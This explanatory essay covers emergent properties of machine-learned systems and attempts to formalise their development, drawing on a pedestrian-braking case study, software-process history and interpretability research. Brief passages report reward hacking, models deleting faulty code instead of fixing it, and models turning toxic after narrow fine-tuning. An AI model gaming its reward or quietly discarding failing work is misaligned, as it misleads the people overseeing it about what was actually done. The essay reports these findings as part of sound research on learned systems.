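# Emergent properties of learned systems and whether their development can be formalised

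## How learned systems get their properties

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer fits a mathematical function to examples. The result is called a learned system, and its behaviour depends much more on parameters fitted to data than on rules a programmer wrote. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. A small vision model for a car has several million of them, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. People choose the examples, the general form of the function and a measure of success, but not the individual parameter values. An optimiser, which is itself an ordinary program, searches for values that do well on that measure.

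Learned systems therefore have properties that no one deliberately gave them. A model trained to find people in photographs may also find them in drawings, or may miss everyone who uses a wheelchair, and its makers cannot trace either behaviour to a line of code. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) traces how this came about. In the machine learning of the 1990s, systems learned how to do a task from examples, but experts still wrote the code that turned raw images or sentences into useful features. With deep learning, from about 2010, systems learned the features as well. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, also gained abilities that nobody had trained them for.

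Specialists disagree about how precisely this development can be described. Machine learning engineers mostly find out what a model does by running it. Process modellers document the workflow around the model, formal methods researchers try to prove properties of the model or its training, and learning theorists look for mathematical laws of training. These groups often use the same words for different things.

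### The world and the machine

Suppose a car maker wants a system that recognises pedestrians with a probability above 0.99, an example close to one in *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022). Whether the system meets this requirement depends more on the streets where it is used than on its software.

The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated the two. A requirement, in his sense, is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A specification is a condition on the interface between world and machine, and it may mention only events and states that both share. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* he adds that it may constrain only what the machine controls. A third description, of how the world behaves regardless of the machine, connects them. With R for the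 requirement, S for the specification and E for the facts about the environment, Jackson writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who grants E and S can deduce R without knowing anything further about the world.

His example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the machine controlling it cannot observe the floor. It can only read sensors and switch a motor. Its specification, "when the sensor turns on, switch the motor off", works because of two facts about the lift. The sensor at each floor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

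Engineers check for these two kinds of failure separately. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, here that the program does switch the motor off. Validation checks that it serves its intended purpose, here that people can step out safely. Testing can contribute to both, but it only samples what a program might do. Formal methods aim to cover every case by using mathematical logic to specify systems and prove that they meet their specifications. According to Urban and Miné's *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), all such methods must be sound, meaning that any property a tool establishes must be true of the program's actual executions. Aircraft makers already use formal methods. One tool, Astrée, checks that flight software of up to a few million lines has no run-time errors.

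### The conventional route

In conventional software development, an engineer turns a requirement into a specification, then a design, then code, which others verify. In *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, Giray (2020) describes the resulting program as one that engineers implement explicitly and can break into units such as functions and classes. People make decisions at every step and record each one in text that others can read.

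The difficulties with pedestrian detection begin with the specification. The world and the machine share an array of pixel values from a camera, perhaps a radar signal, and a command to the brakes. A specification in Jackson's sense would have to state for which arrays the machine must report a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that condition down. Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and observes that it leaves out people in wheelchairs. Jackson met the same difficulty in a system for airlines, where it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. His remedy was to build descriptions only from terms that people can apply reliably. "Pedestrian" is hard to apply reliably when the evidence is a few dozen grey pixels at dusk.

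Engineers can still write fragments of a specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, list several: the heights of pedestrians follow a known distribution, a pedestrian's image must fit some outline, and a figure inside a shop window is probably a mannequin. A programmer could build a detector from such rules, and its code might pass verification against them. If a reviewer found that the detector missed wheelchair users, they could identify the outline rule as the cause. But the detector would probably fail validation, falling well short of 0.99, because the rules describe pedestrians badly.

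### The learned route

A learned detector, by contrast, can reach high accuracy but has no full specification to verify it against. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one such system from end to end. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, and a learned model judges from the camera image whether the object is a person. The table shows who or what determined each aspect of the system.

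| Step | What people decided | What the optimiser determined |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Nothing |
| Data | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes; which figures to use for training and which to hold back | Nothing |
| Training target | At least 93% of pedestrians recognised within 80 metres; false alarms in at most 0.1% of images; a loss function | Nothing |
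| Architecture | YOLOv5s, a published design for object detection with 191 layers | Nothing |
| Training | Ten passes through the data, eight images at a time | The values of about 7.5 million parameters, and with them the visual features the model uses |
| Decision threshold | Report a pedestrian when the model's score exceeds 0.448 | The scores themselves |
| Testing | Which groups of images to examine separately, and what counts as a hit | Nothing new; tests reveal what training produced |

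The optimiser has only one row largely to itself, but that row contains nearly everything that distinguishes a pedestrian from a traffic cone.

Training works by repeated small corrections. Write θ for all the parameters together and f_θ(x) for the model's output on an image x, a number p between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the model scores the image as containing a pedestrian. Each training image comes with a label y, which is 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. The loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The SMIRK team kept the default in YOLOv5s, binary cross-entropy, which for a single yes-or-no judgement is

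ℓ(p, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If a pedestrian is present, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.11, an output of 0.5 costs 0.69 and an output of 0.01 costs 4.6. Confident mistakes are expensive. The optimiser takes a small batch of images, computes the average loss L over the batch, and works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. The collection of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. It then moves all the parameters a short distance downhill:

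θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because chance determines which images fall into which batch. From the size of the data set and the batches, SMIRK's detector went through something like 140,000 such steps. (An object detector makes many of these judgements across the cells of an image and must place a box around what it finds, but the loop is the same.)

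The loss only compares outputs with labels on the training images, and contains no reference to legs, faces or safety. Two settings of the parameters that give identical outputs on those images therefore have identical losses, even if only one of them later fails on children. Which setting the optimiser reaches depends partly on chance. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, and a different seed generally leads to different final parameters. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) therefore want developers of safety-critical systems to record seeds, initial parameters and learning rates along with the data, so that others can repeat the run, although repeating it does not explain its outcome.

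Ritz and colleagues also distinguish the statement in natural language (above 0.99) from the performance indicator that developers test (recall, the share of real pedestrians that the model finds) and from the loss that the optimiser reduces. Recall makes a poor loss because it changes only when an image flips from miss to hit, which gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Developers substitute a smoother quantity and hope that recall improves with it. In reinforcement learning, the optimiser raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, and a system can collect high reward while failing at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Ritz and colleagues point out that developers can detect it only if they measure the reward and the training target separately.

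The pedestrian detector in SMIRK shows how a property can come from the training data. People were at first the only objects on the road in the simulated images, and the model at first behaved more like a detector of any object on a road, though nothing in the code showed this. Borg and colleagues found that they had to add images of cylinders, labelled as containing no pedestrian, before the model could tell people from simple shapes. These images made up 0.23% of the development data. Even with them, the threshold that the team had set for false alarms in 0.1% of images gave 0.42% within 80 metres on new test images, which contained cones and spheres. A second learned component, which rejects images unlike the training data, brought false alarms back under the limit. On the final verification data, it also raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

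The detector alone reached a recall of 0.979 on all of the verification images, below the required 0.99. Within 80 metres, the range for which the team had designed it, recall was 0.9986, which meets the requirement. For pedestrians partly outside the frame, it was 0.84. The requirement does not determine which of these numbers matters, because it does not define the population of pedestrians to which its probability applies. Kuwajima and colleagues propose to fix this by treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design specification. Their example assigns shares to conditions, such as 40% to fine days and 10% to rainy nights, and sets acceptable error rates for each. The white paper on certified systems also counts the data set as part of the specification. This seems right but incomplete. A data set can be checked for balance and coverage,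 but it does not specify what the model should do between its examples.

High recall is not enough for validation either. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment every time, but still hit two of them. One was running towards the car from 20 metres away while the car travelled at 16 metres per second, which left about a second to stop. SMIRK recognised the pedestrians, but the facts about stopping distance, Jackson's E, determined the outcome. All of these results come from a simulator with clear weather, no other traffic and eight human figures, so they illustrate the route better than they predict performance on a real road.

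The two routes are also not entirely separate. SMIRK surrounds its learned parts with hand-written code, including a rule that pedestrians do not fly.

### Four senses of "emergent"

Bommasani and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". From here on, unless stated otherwise, an emergent property is one that a system acquires in training without anyone explicitly constructing it. It need not be surprising, sudden or bad. The visual features inside SMIRK's detector are emergent in this sense, and so is the detector's early tendency to confuse people with simple shapes.

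Research on language models often uses "emergent" in a narrower sense, for an ability that small models lack and large ones have. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) gives this as the original definition for such models. It reports that early work found the changes abrupt and unpredictable, while later work found that they can also look smooth. "Abrupt capability" is a clearer name for an ability that stays near chance level in smaller or less-trained models and then rises sharply. Whether such jumps are real is a separate dispute.

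Philosophers and systems engineers use "emergent" in an older sense, for properties that belong to a whole and to none of its parts. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, gives the example of temperature, which a gas has but a single atom does not. Similarly, the word "collision" has a meaning for a car but not for its brakes or steering alone. Some researchers have tried to measure this kind of emergence inside language models. The 2024 survey describes a definition that compares how much uncertainty falls over a whole sequence of text with how much it falls for individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

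Rushby is concerned with a fourth use of "emergence", for failures that nobody intended or foresaw. These occur in conventional software too, even after proof. Engineers may verify that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C deliver another, then find that C disturbs how A and B work together in a way no one had considered. Or they may have left out a property because it did not occur to them that they would care about it. Rushby suspects that "emergence" here is "more glitter than substance" and attributes the failures to ignorance, which better analysis can reduce.

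In-context learning in GPT-3 is a famous example that has done much to blur these uses. The model could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Bommasani and colleagues note that no one had specifically trained for this ability or anticipated it, and they attribute it to scale, since GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor. The ability was therefore induced, linked to size and unforeseen. Most emergent properties are less dramatic. For example, when a detector learns to use the outline of a pair of legs, the property is induced but neither abrupt nor unwelcome, and most engineers would have guessed at it beforehand.

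### What it would mean to formalise development

"Formalising development" is just as ambiguous, and people who disagree about whether it is possible sometimes mean different projects. SMIRK's detector can serve for all of these projects.

A process model describes the activities in a project, what each produces and what each depends on. Ritz and colleagues express such a model in logic, which makes it possible to check statements like "validation did not start before a trained model existed". These statements are about the workflow, so they can be true even if the project's detector is useless.

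Other researchers treat the trained model as a fixed mathematical object and prove facts about it, for example that no change in brightness below a certain size makes the detector miss the pedestrian in a given image. The proof does not depend on how the parameters got their values. Urban and Miné report that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning work this way.

Much less work targets training and data preparation, which Urban and Miné call critical but often neglected. This work seeks guarantees about a training run, such as a proof that no single mislabelled image in the training data could have changed the detector's answer on a particular test image. Such a proof would cover many possible runs, including ones that nobody carried out.

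Learning theorists have an even more general goal. They want laws of training dynamics, which describe how parameters and behaviour change during training. Such a law might describe how quickly errors on partly hidden pedestrians fall as the number of examples grows, for any model of a certain type. It would resemble physics more than program verification, and it could be accurate on average without guaranteeing how the detector in a particular car will perform.

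Success in one of these projects does not ensure success in the others. Developers can record their entire workflow without proving anything about the model, and even a theorem about one model would not let them predict what the next training run will produce. How much each project can contribute depends on three questions that specialists disagree about.

One question is whether people can predict capabilities before they appear. The SMIRK team expected partly visible pedestrians to be difficult because earlier work had found the same, but it could not calculate 0.84 in advance. Engineers can plan development if laws of training let them calculate such numbers and anticipate abilities that no one has thought to test for; otherwise, they can find out only by experiment.

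Another question is whether the training target fixes the properties of the result. The cylinder example suggests that it does so only loosely, since changing a few hundred images produced a different notion of "pedestrian" even though the goal and the loss stayed the same. But the example could also be evidence that people can get all the control they need by choosing data carefully. What matters is how much the properties can still vary after developers have chosen the data, the loss and the architecture, and whether that variation affects behaviour that anyone cares about.

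The last question is whether evidence about how a system was developed supports claims about the system itself. Borg and colleagues followed a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 artifacts, which are things that a development activity produces or uses, such as a data set, a model or a test result. They assembled these into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some of the artifacts are measurements of the detector. Others record that qualified people inspected the requirements, or that the testers had no part in training the model. A regulator reading the safety case has to decide how much these records should count when the measurements are incomplete.

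## The engineering view that properties are found by experiment

Most people who build learned systems find out what a model will do by training it, measuring it, changing something and training it again, and by watching how it behaves after release. They do not expect to deduce its behaviour in advance. The SMIRK team worked this way when it noticed that its detector confused people with simple shapes and added images of cylinders to correct the error.

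One argument for finding properties by experiment is that engineers can measure how reliable a model is without a theory of how it works. Suppose they test a pedestrian detector on n images, picked at random from the conditions it will meet, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, so 3,000 images without an error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. The calculation is the same for a short program, a network with billions of parameters or a human inspector, because it does not depend on how they produce their answers. Proving that the detector is correct would require a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian, which nobody can write.

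Experiments also reveal properties that nobody had thought to specify. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a network that engineers had trained only to control a steering wheel. A visualisation of what it responded to showed that it had learned to pick out lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that researchers at OpenAI trained language models on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models took on toxic or sarcastic personas and gave harmful advice. Researchers have also read the intermediate notes that reasoning models write and caught models deleting faulty code instead of fixing it. It is hard to imagine a specification written beforehand that would have ruled out all of these behaviours.

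The 3/n bound from sampling holds only if the test images resemble those in use, and sampling requires a very large number of trials when failures must be very rare. To show with the same confidence that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its operators would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. Kuwajima and colleagues propose shortening the distance with simulation and staged rare events on test tracks, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation is realistic enough. Monitoring after release addresses some of the remaining doubt. In his talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich (2025) included in this monitoring the detection of anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions for which engineers designed the system. One of his headings is "Design is never finished".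 But if engineers respond to what they detect by retraining, they have a new model, and it is unclear how many of the old miles still count as evidence of its safety.

### Changing anything changes everything

The miles driven before a correction would still count in full if the correction affected only the fault it was meant to fix. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that changes are never quite so isolated, and calls this principle CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper is about maintaining live prediction systems and was written well before today's language models. If engineers add or remove an input, or change the distribution of its values, the model's use of all the other inputs may change. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, the choice of data and almost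 any other adjustment.

A small example shows the mechanism. A model predicts house prices from floor area (a), number of bedrooms (b) and closeness to the city centre (c). Each input is in standard deviations from its average, and the price is in units of £10,000 above or below the average price. Central homes tend to be small, so area has a correlation of −0.5 with closeness. It has a correlation of 0.6 with bedrooms, while bedrooms and closeness are uncorrelated. With all three inputs, training gives

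price = 2a + b + c

Now the supplier of the floor areas goes out of business, and the engineers retrain without them. The best linear guess at the missing area is 0.6b − 0.5c. Least-squares training in effect puts this guess where the area used to be:

price = 2(0.6b − 0.5c) + b + c = 2.2b + 0c

| Situation at training | Weight on area | Weight on bedrooms | Weight on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
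| All three inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Area removed | none | 2.2 | 0 |
| Area removed, and central homes no longer smaller | none | 2.2 | 1 |

The weight on bedrooms has more than doubled and the weight on closeness has fallen to zero, although buyers value location as much as before. In the retrained model, a central home's gain from its location exactly cancels its loss from probably being small. The retrained model still accounts for about three quarters of the variation in price that the full model explained, so an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss that it now ignores location. In the last row, builders have put up large flats in the centre until area and closeness are uncorrelated. The best weight on closeness is then 1 again, and a model still in use with a weight of 0 becomes wrong even though nobody has changed it.

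This defeats modular reasoning, the practice of judging a change to one component without re-examining the others. In conventional software, an engineer can replace a sorting routine with a faster one, and the programs that call it will still work as long as the new routine meets the old specification. A learned component has no full specification, and other components may depend on its particular mistakes. Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one model in a group can make the group worse. Suppose three detectors vote on 100 images and each is wrong on ten, with no overlap. The majority is then always right. The engineers retrain the first detector and halve its errors to five, but the second detector also gets those five images wrong. The vote now fails on five images, even though each detector, tested alone, has either improved or stayed the same.

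*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that the usual training algorithms search locally and can settle on any of several optima. This makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment, so that work may have to be repeated.

Conventional software can have hidden dependencies too, so its contrast with learned systems should not be exaggerated. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells a case involving software that measures semiconductor wafers. Other programs had come to rely on data that its developers considered private, and when the developers fixed a bug, programs that had compensated for it began to overcompensate. She also recalls the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which brought down 8.5 million Windows systems. The company had validated its code months earlier, and the faulty update contained only data. For learned systems, "everything" is an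 overstatement, since the house-price weights would not have changed if area had been uncorrelated with the other inputs. Sculley and colleagues themselves recommend isolating models where a problem divides naturally, and tracking predictions separately for different groups of cases. Still, the wafer engineers could find the hidden dependency and write it into the interface, whereas the dependencies in a large network are spread over millions of parameters, with no obvious place to write them down.

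### Conventional quality measures

Kuwajima and colleagues tried to find out how much of conventional quality assurance fails when a system contains learned models. They used SQuARE, an international standard that breaks software quality into characteristics such as reliability, then into formulas, then into elements that someone can count or time. For each of 366 elements, they asked whether it would become unmeasurable because learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, transparency or robustness (stability of the output under slight changes to the input).

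Of the 1,464 combinations, they identified 20 as problems. The lack of requirements specifications accounts for eight and the lack of robustness for seven, against three for transparency and two for design specifications. One of the standard's formulas shows why the first two matter so much. It defines functional correctness as

X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For a system that brakes for pedestrians, nobody can settle B, because it is unclear whether recognising a child under an umbrella is a separate function. That is the missing requirements specification. A is uncertain because a slight change in the image may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Other elements on the list include failure counts, which come out too low when rare cases do not turn up during the test, and the number of redundant components, since two models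 with the same blind spot do not back each other up.

The low count of 20 elements out of 1,464 (1.4%) is a poor guide to how far conventional standards still apply. It gives the number of incorrect functions the same weight as any other element, and it records the judgement of three engineers, who did not try the measures out on a project. They found no problem with any of the 22 security elements, which seems optimistic because the same paper warns that attackers can fool image recognition with changes too small for people to see.

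Kuwajima and colleagues suggest remedies that would bring the standard closer to experiment. Quality measures would include the number of trials and the variance of the results. For rare cases, which nobody can list completely, the measures would be how much effort a team puts into the search and how many new cases it finds in a given time. They still want engineers to specify as much as they can and to let example data stand in for the rest.

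### The V-model

The lack of specifications also affects how engineers organise a project. The V-model is a V-shaped diagram of conventional development. Down the left arm, engineers turn the requirement into a specification for the system, then into specifications for its components, and finally into code. Up the right arm, they check each component, then the components together, then the whole system, and finally whether the system serves its purpose. Each check uses the standard set at the same level on the left. Precise specifications also let different companies build different components, which is how car makers work. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, requires a traceable path from requirements to design.

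According to Shaw, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Engineers have long worked with failure rates for sensors and valves, so probability alone cannot be the whole difficulty. A more serious difficulty is that they can conclude little about a larger system from the failure rate of a learned component. Imagine a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, in a car that takes ten images before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the detector misses certain people every time, perhaps because of an unusual coat, the chance is 1%. Both detectors meet the specification "recall of 0.99". To tell them apart, the engineers who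 assemble the car need to know why the detector fails or test it again in the car.

Other specialists adapt the V-model. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* keeps the ISO 26262 principle that the rigour of development should match the danger, but amends the rules that do not fit and adds new ones for collecting data and selecting models. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) works out what each phase of the V-model would involve for a learned component. These adaptations conflict with Koopman's view less than they may seem to, because the V-model can still serve as a list of activities even if engineers can no longer argue from the specifications of the parts to the behaviour of the whole. Koopman does not recommend simply testing more, either. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, covers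 Koopman's June 2026 talk on machine learning in robotaxis and other physical systems.

### Sufficient correctness

Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon, presented her paper as a keynote at the FSE 2026 conference in July. She thinks people in her field never achieved the correctness they claimed to aim for, and hopes that generative AI will force them to admit this. The output of generative AI is a prediction, which she describes as "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Any assurance about that output therefore has to be stated as a probability.

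She also argues that much of what makes software fit for its purpose is tacit. One example, simplified from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave "all controlled variables as they were" after any fault, and a fault occurred just after it had opened the catalyst valve. The system engineers had meant that temperature and pressure should stay the same, but the programmers had taken "variables" to mean those in their software, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. In Jackson's terms, the specification did not deliver the requirement, and only someone who knew the chemistry could have seen this. Shaw also visited a chemical plant where experienced operators had noticed trouble early from a smell or a change in sound. They lost those signals when the company moved them to a central control room, and a model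 trained on the plant's digital records would never have had them.

Since engineers cannot write everything down, Shaw wants them to aim for "sufficient correctness". For each project, they decide which properties matter and how confident they need to be about each. The standard rises with the harm a failure would do, and with the degree of automation, because people are then less likely to notice and step in. In place of a specification she proposes a credential, a set of entries of the form

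⟨attribute, value, credibility, provenance⟩

The last two fields record how far to trust the value and where it came from. A credential for SMIRK's detector might give a recall of 0.99 as a requirement, 0.979 as a measurement on all verification images and 0.9986 as a measurement within 80 metres, so the disagreement would stay on record. An entry can also come from a proof, so engineers could use formal methods wherever they are worth the effort.

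Shaw goes too far when she calls the statistical basis of machine learning "unsound" and says that it does not permit rigorous reasoning. The 3/n bound is rigorous reasoning about probabilities, though it gives no assurance that the test images represent the world. Her proposal is also unfinished, as she admits. Engineers would need a catalogue that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and rigour, and none exists.

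Emergent properties pose a harder problem, because a credential has entries only for attributes that someone thought to list. Nobody would have listed the share of cylinders that the detector mistakes for people before the SMIRK team tried simple shapes. Sufficient correctness helps engineers decide when they have tested a known property enough, but it helps much less in deciding how long to look for unknown ones. The discovery rate that Kuwajima and colleagues suggest is at least a start on that second decision.

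### Grown, not built

Some researchers look for unknown properties inside the model. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, studies the computations that a trained network carries out. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, credits his fellow co-founder Chris Olah with the experimental view's best-known phrase, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but the resulting structure is, in Amodei's words, "unpredictable and difficult to understand or explain". In an *MIT Technology Review* interview quoted by Futurism, Amodei's colleague Josh Batson calls the work a biological type of analysis and adds, "It's not like math or physics."

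The experiments resemble those in biology. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced chains of features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates "Dallas", then "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Changing part of a network and observing the effect gives better evidence of what that part does than only watching outputs. This work is far from complete, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

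"Grown" seems an accurate description of how developers work today. It is weaker as an argument that development follows no laws that people could use, since plants grow according to chemistry. In a footnote, Amodei compares AI systems to snowflakes and cellular automata, which people understand in principle but can't explain in every detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and each state usually determines the next exactly.

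### Alchemy and the steam engine

Machine learning researchers argued publicly about this in December 2017. At NIPS, the field's largest conference, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. He told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017) and complained that the field relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood.

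In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. He argued that working artifacts have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also warned against insisting on theory first. The field neglected neural networks for over ten years, he wrote, because they came with no guarantee that training would converge, even though there was ample evidence that they worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

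LeCun's historical examples are good support for building something before understanding it, but not for the stronger claim that understanding will never come, because in every example it did. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) adds the case of cryptography, which went a long time without a theory before acquiring one. The post compares the subject before Claude Shannon's work, and before Diffie and Hellman's, to alchemy.

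Rahimi and LeCun also disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding, and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself. Rahimi later asked for better experiments, which engineers could run without proving a theorem. The news article *Google AI Expert* reports that he and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, and running basic sanity tests on its results.

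### Could anyone have derived it?

When engineers say they found a property by experiment, they may mean that nobody could have derived it, or only that nobody has. In the strictest sense, someone always could, because a training run is a computation whose final parameters follow from the code, the data, the seed and the exact behaviour of the hardware. Running the program is one way to derive them. The practical claim is therefore that there is no shorter way to learn what a model will do than to train it and look.

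Entanglement does not establish that claim. In the house-price example, removing one input changed both remaining weights, but a few correlations were enough to calculate the new weights before anyone retrained the model. This calculation is possible because the model is linear and the loss is squared error. Nobody has a comparable formula for the individual parameters of a deep network, though learning theorists are looking for laws that would predict broader quantities. Until they succeed, a failure to derive a property is evidence of the limits of current theory and only weak evidence that the derivation is impossible.

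Some derivations fail because the description of the project leaves out something that affects the result, and better theory would not fix this. If a team specifies the data, the loss and the architecture but not the seed, it cannot derive whether the model will have a property that varies from seed to seed. Experiments on underspecification have found such properties. At most, the team could derive how often the property will occur. Similarly, the house-price team could not have predicted from any theory of training that builders would put large flats in the city centre, so it needs monitoring to detect such changes.

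Validation cannot be derived from a theory of training either. Someone who could calculate every output of a pedestrian detector in advance would still have to find out whether people want those outputs on a real street. But the same is true of ordinary code. The chemical reactor's programmers could have proved that their software left the valve as it was, and the reactor would still have overheated.

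## The process-modelling view that the workflow can be formalised

Training is only one step in making a learned system. Someone has to decide what a pedestrian detector is for, choose the images, start the training run, test the result and judge whether to go back a step. Each of these activities uses what other activities have produced. Process modellers propose to describe these dependencies in mathematical notation. The description can be exact even if the team doesn't know why its detector mistakes cylinders for people.

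Ritz and colleagues open their paper by saying that learned models acquire properties "in a seemingly uncontrollable manner", but that "the underlying processes can be described in a formal way". They use "processes" to mean the work of a development project, not the path that the parameters take during training. Software engineers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether that work could be formalised.

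### Software processes as software

Osterweil (1987), in *Software Processes Are Software Too*, proposed that developers write programs to describe how they develop software. He distinguished a process, such as cooking dinner, from its description, such as a recipe, which can guide any number of dinners. Software teams built products with millions of lines of code but kept their process descriptions in their managers' heads, and lost them when a manager resigned or was promoted.

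Osterweil's worked example is a program for testing other programs. It runs a set of test cases, compares each output and running time with what the test case demands, and stops at the first failure. He calls the decision to stop there arbitrary, but because it is written down, another team can see it and object. The example was longer than he thought readers would expect, because he had to define test cases and test results first. He also thought it likely to contain errors, and saw this as an argument for a precise language, in which a computer could find some of them. When his group at the University of Colorado wrote out the waterfall model, in which a project moves in a straight line from requirements to design to code to testing, the result was "trivial and incomplete code".

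Osterweil presented the paper at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). M. M. Lehman of Imperial College replied to it there, and his reply was published as *Process Models, Process Programs, Programming Support* (Lehman, 1987). According to ICSE's *Process Programming Deja Vu*, the talk and Lehman's "contrasting remarks" split the audience, and ten years later the conference honoured both men for the most influential papers from the year of the talk. Osterweil admitted on that occasion that he had leaned "a bit too heavily" on code.

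In *Software Processes Are Software Too, Revisited*, Osterweil (1997) denied that he wanted to reduce all development work to instructions for a computer. A process program can name a human task and let the person decide how to do it. He also thought that much of the dispute had been "largely philosophical" and that nobody could settle it, because software engineers had no agreed definition of software or of a process.

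*Software Processes*, by Cugola and Ghezzi, which expands a 1998 keynote talk, lists 14 environments that researchers and companies built around this idea. In each environment, an interpreter read a description of the process and guided developers through it or, in some cases, forced them to follow it. None of the environments came into general use, although some of the ideas survived in tools for managing software versions. Cugola and Ghezzi attributed the failure to how the environments treated people. The descriptions prescribed a sequence of detailed actions, and when developers departed from it for a good reason, the description no longer matched the project. They thought it was often more important to state what people must not do and otherwise leave them free.

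This history is less discouraging for learned systems than it seems, because computers already carry out training and much of the testing. They run scripts that produce logs, so a process description can cover those steps without telling anyone how to work. People still choose and label the images and decide what counts as a pedestrian, and prescribing how they do this remains difficult.

### Faking a rational process

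Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, doubted that any real project could follow an ideal process. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Developers discover many of the relevant facts only while they are building, and some of these facts invalidate earlier decisions. Even the small examples in textbooks have been polished "until the author has shown us what he wishes he had done".

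Parnas and Clements recommended that a team fake the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced and, when something changes, correcting them as though the change had been part of the original design. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a clean proof instead of the tortuous route by which they found it. Parnas and Clements also argued that the most useful way to describe a process is by its work products, giving for each one the criteria it must meet, the kind of person who should make it and the information that person needs. As evidence that the effort is worthwhile, they cite a requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software, which testers were still using years after it was written.

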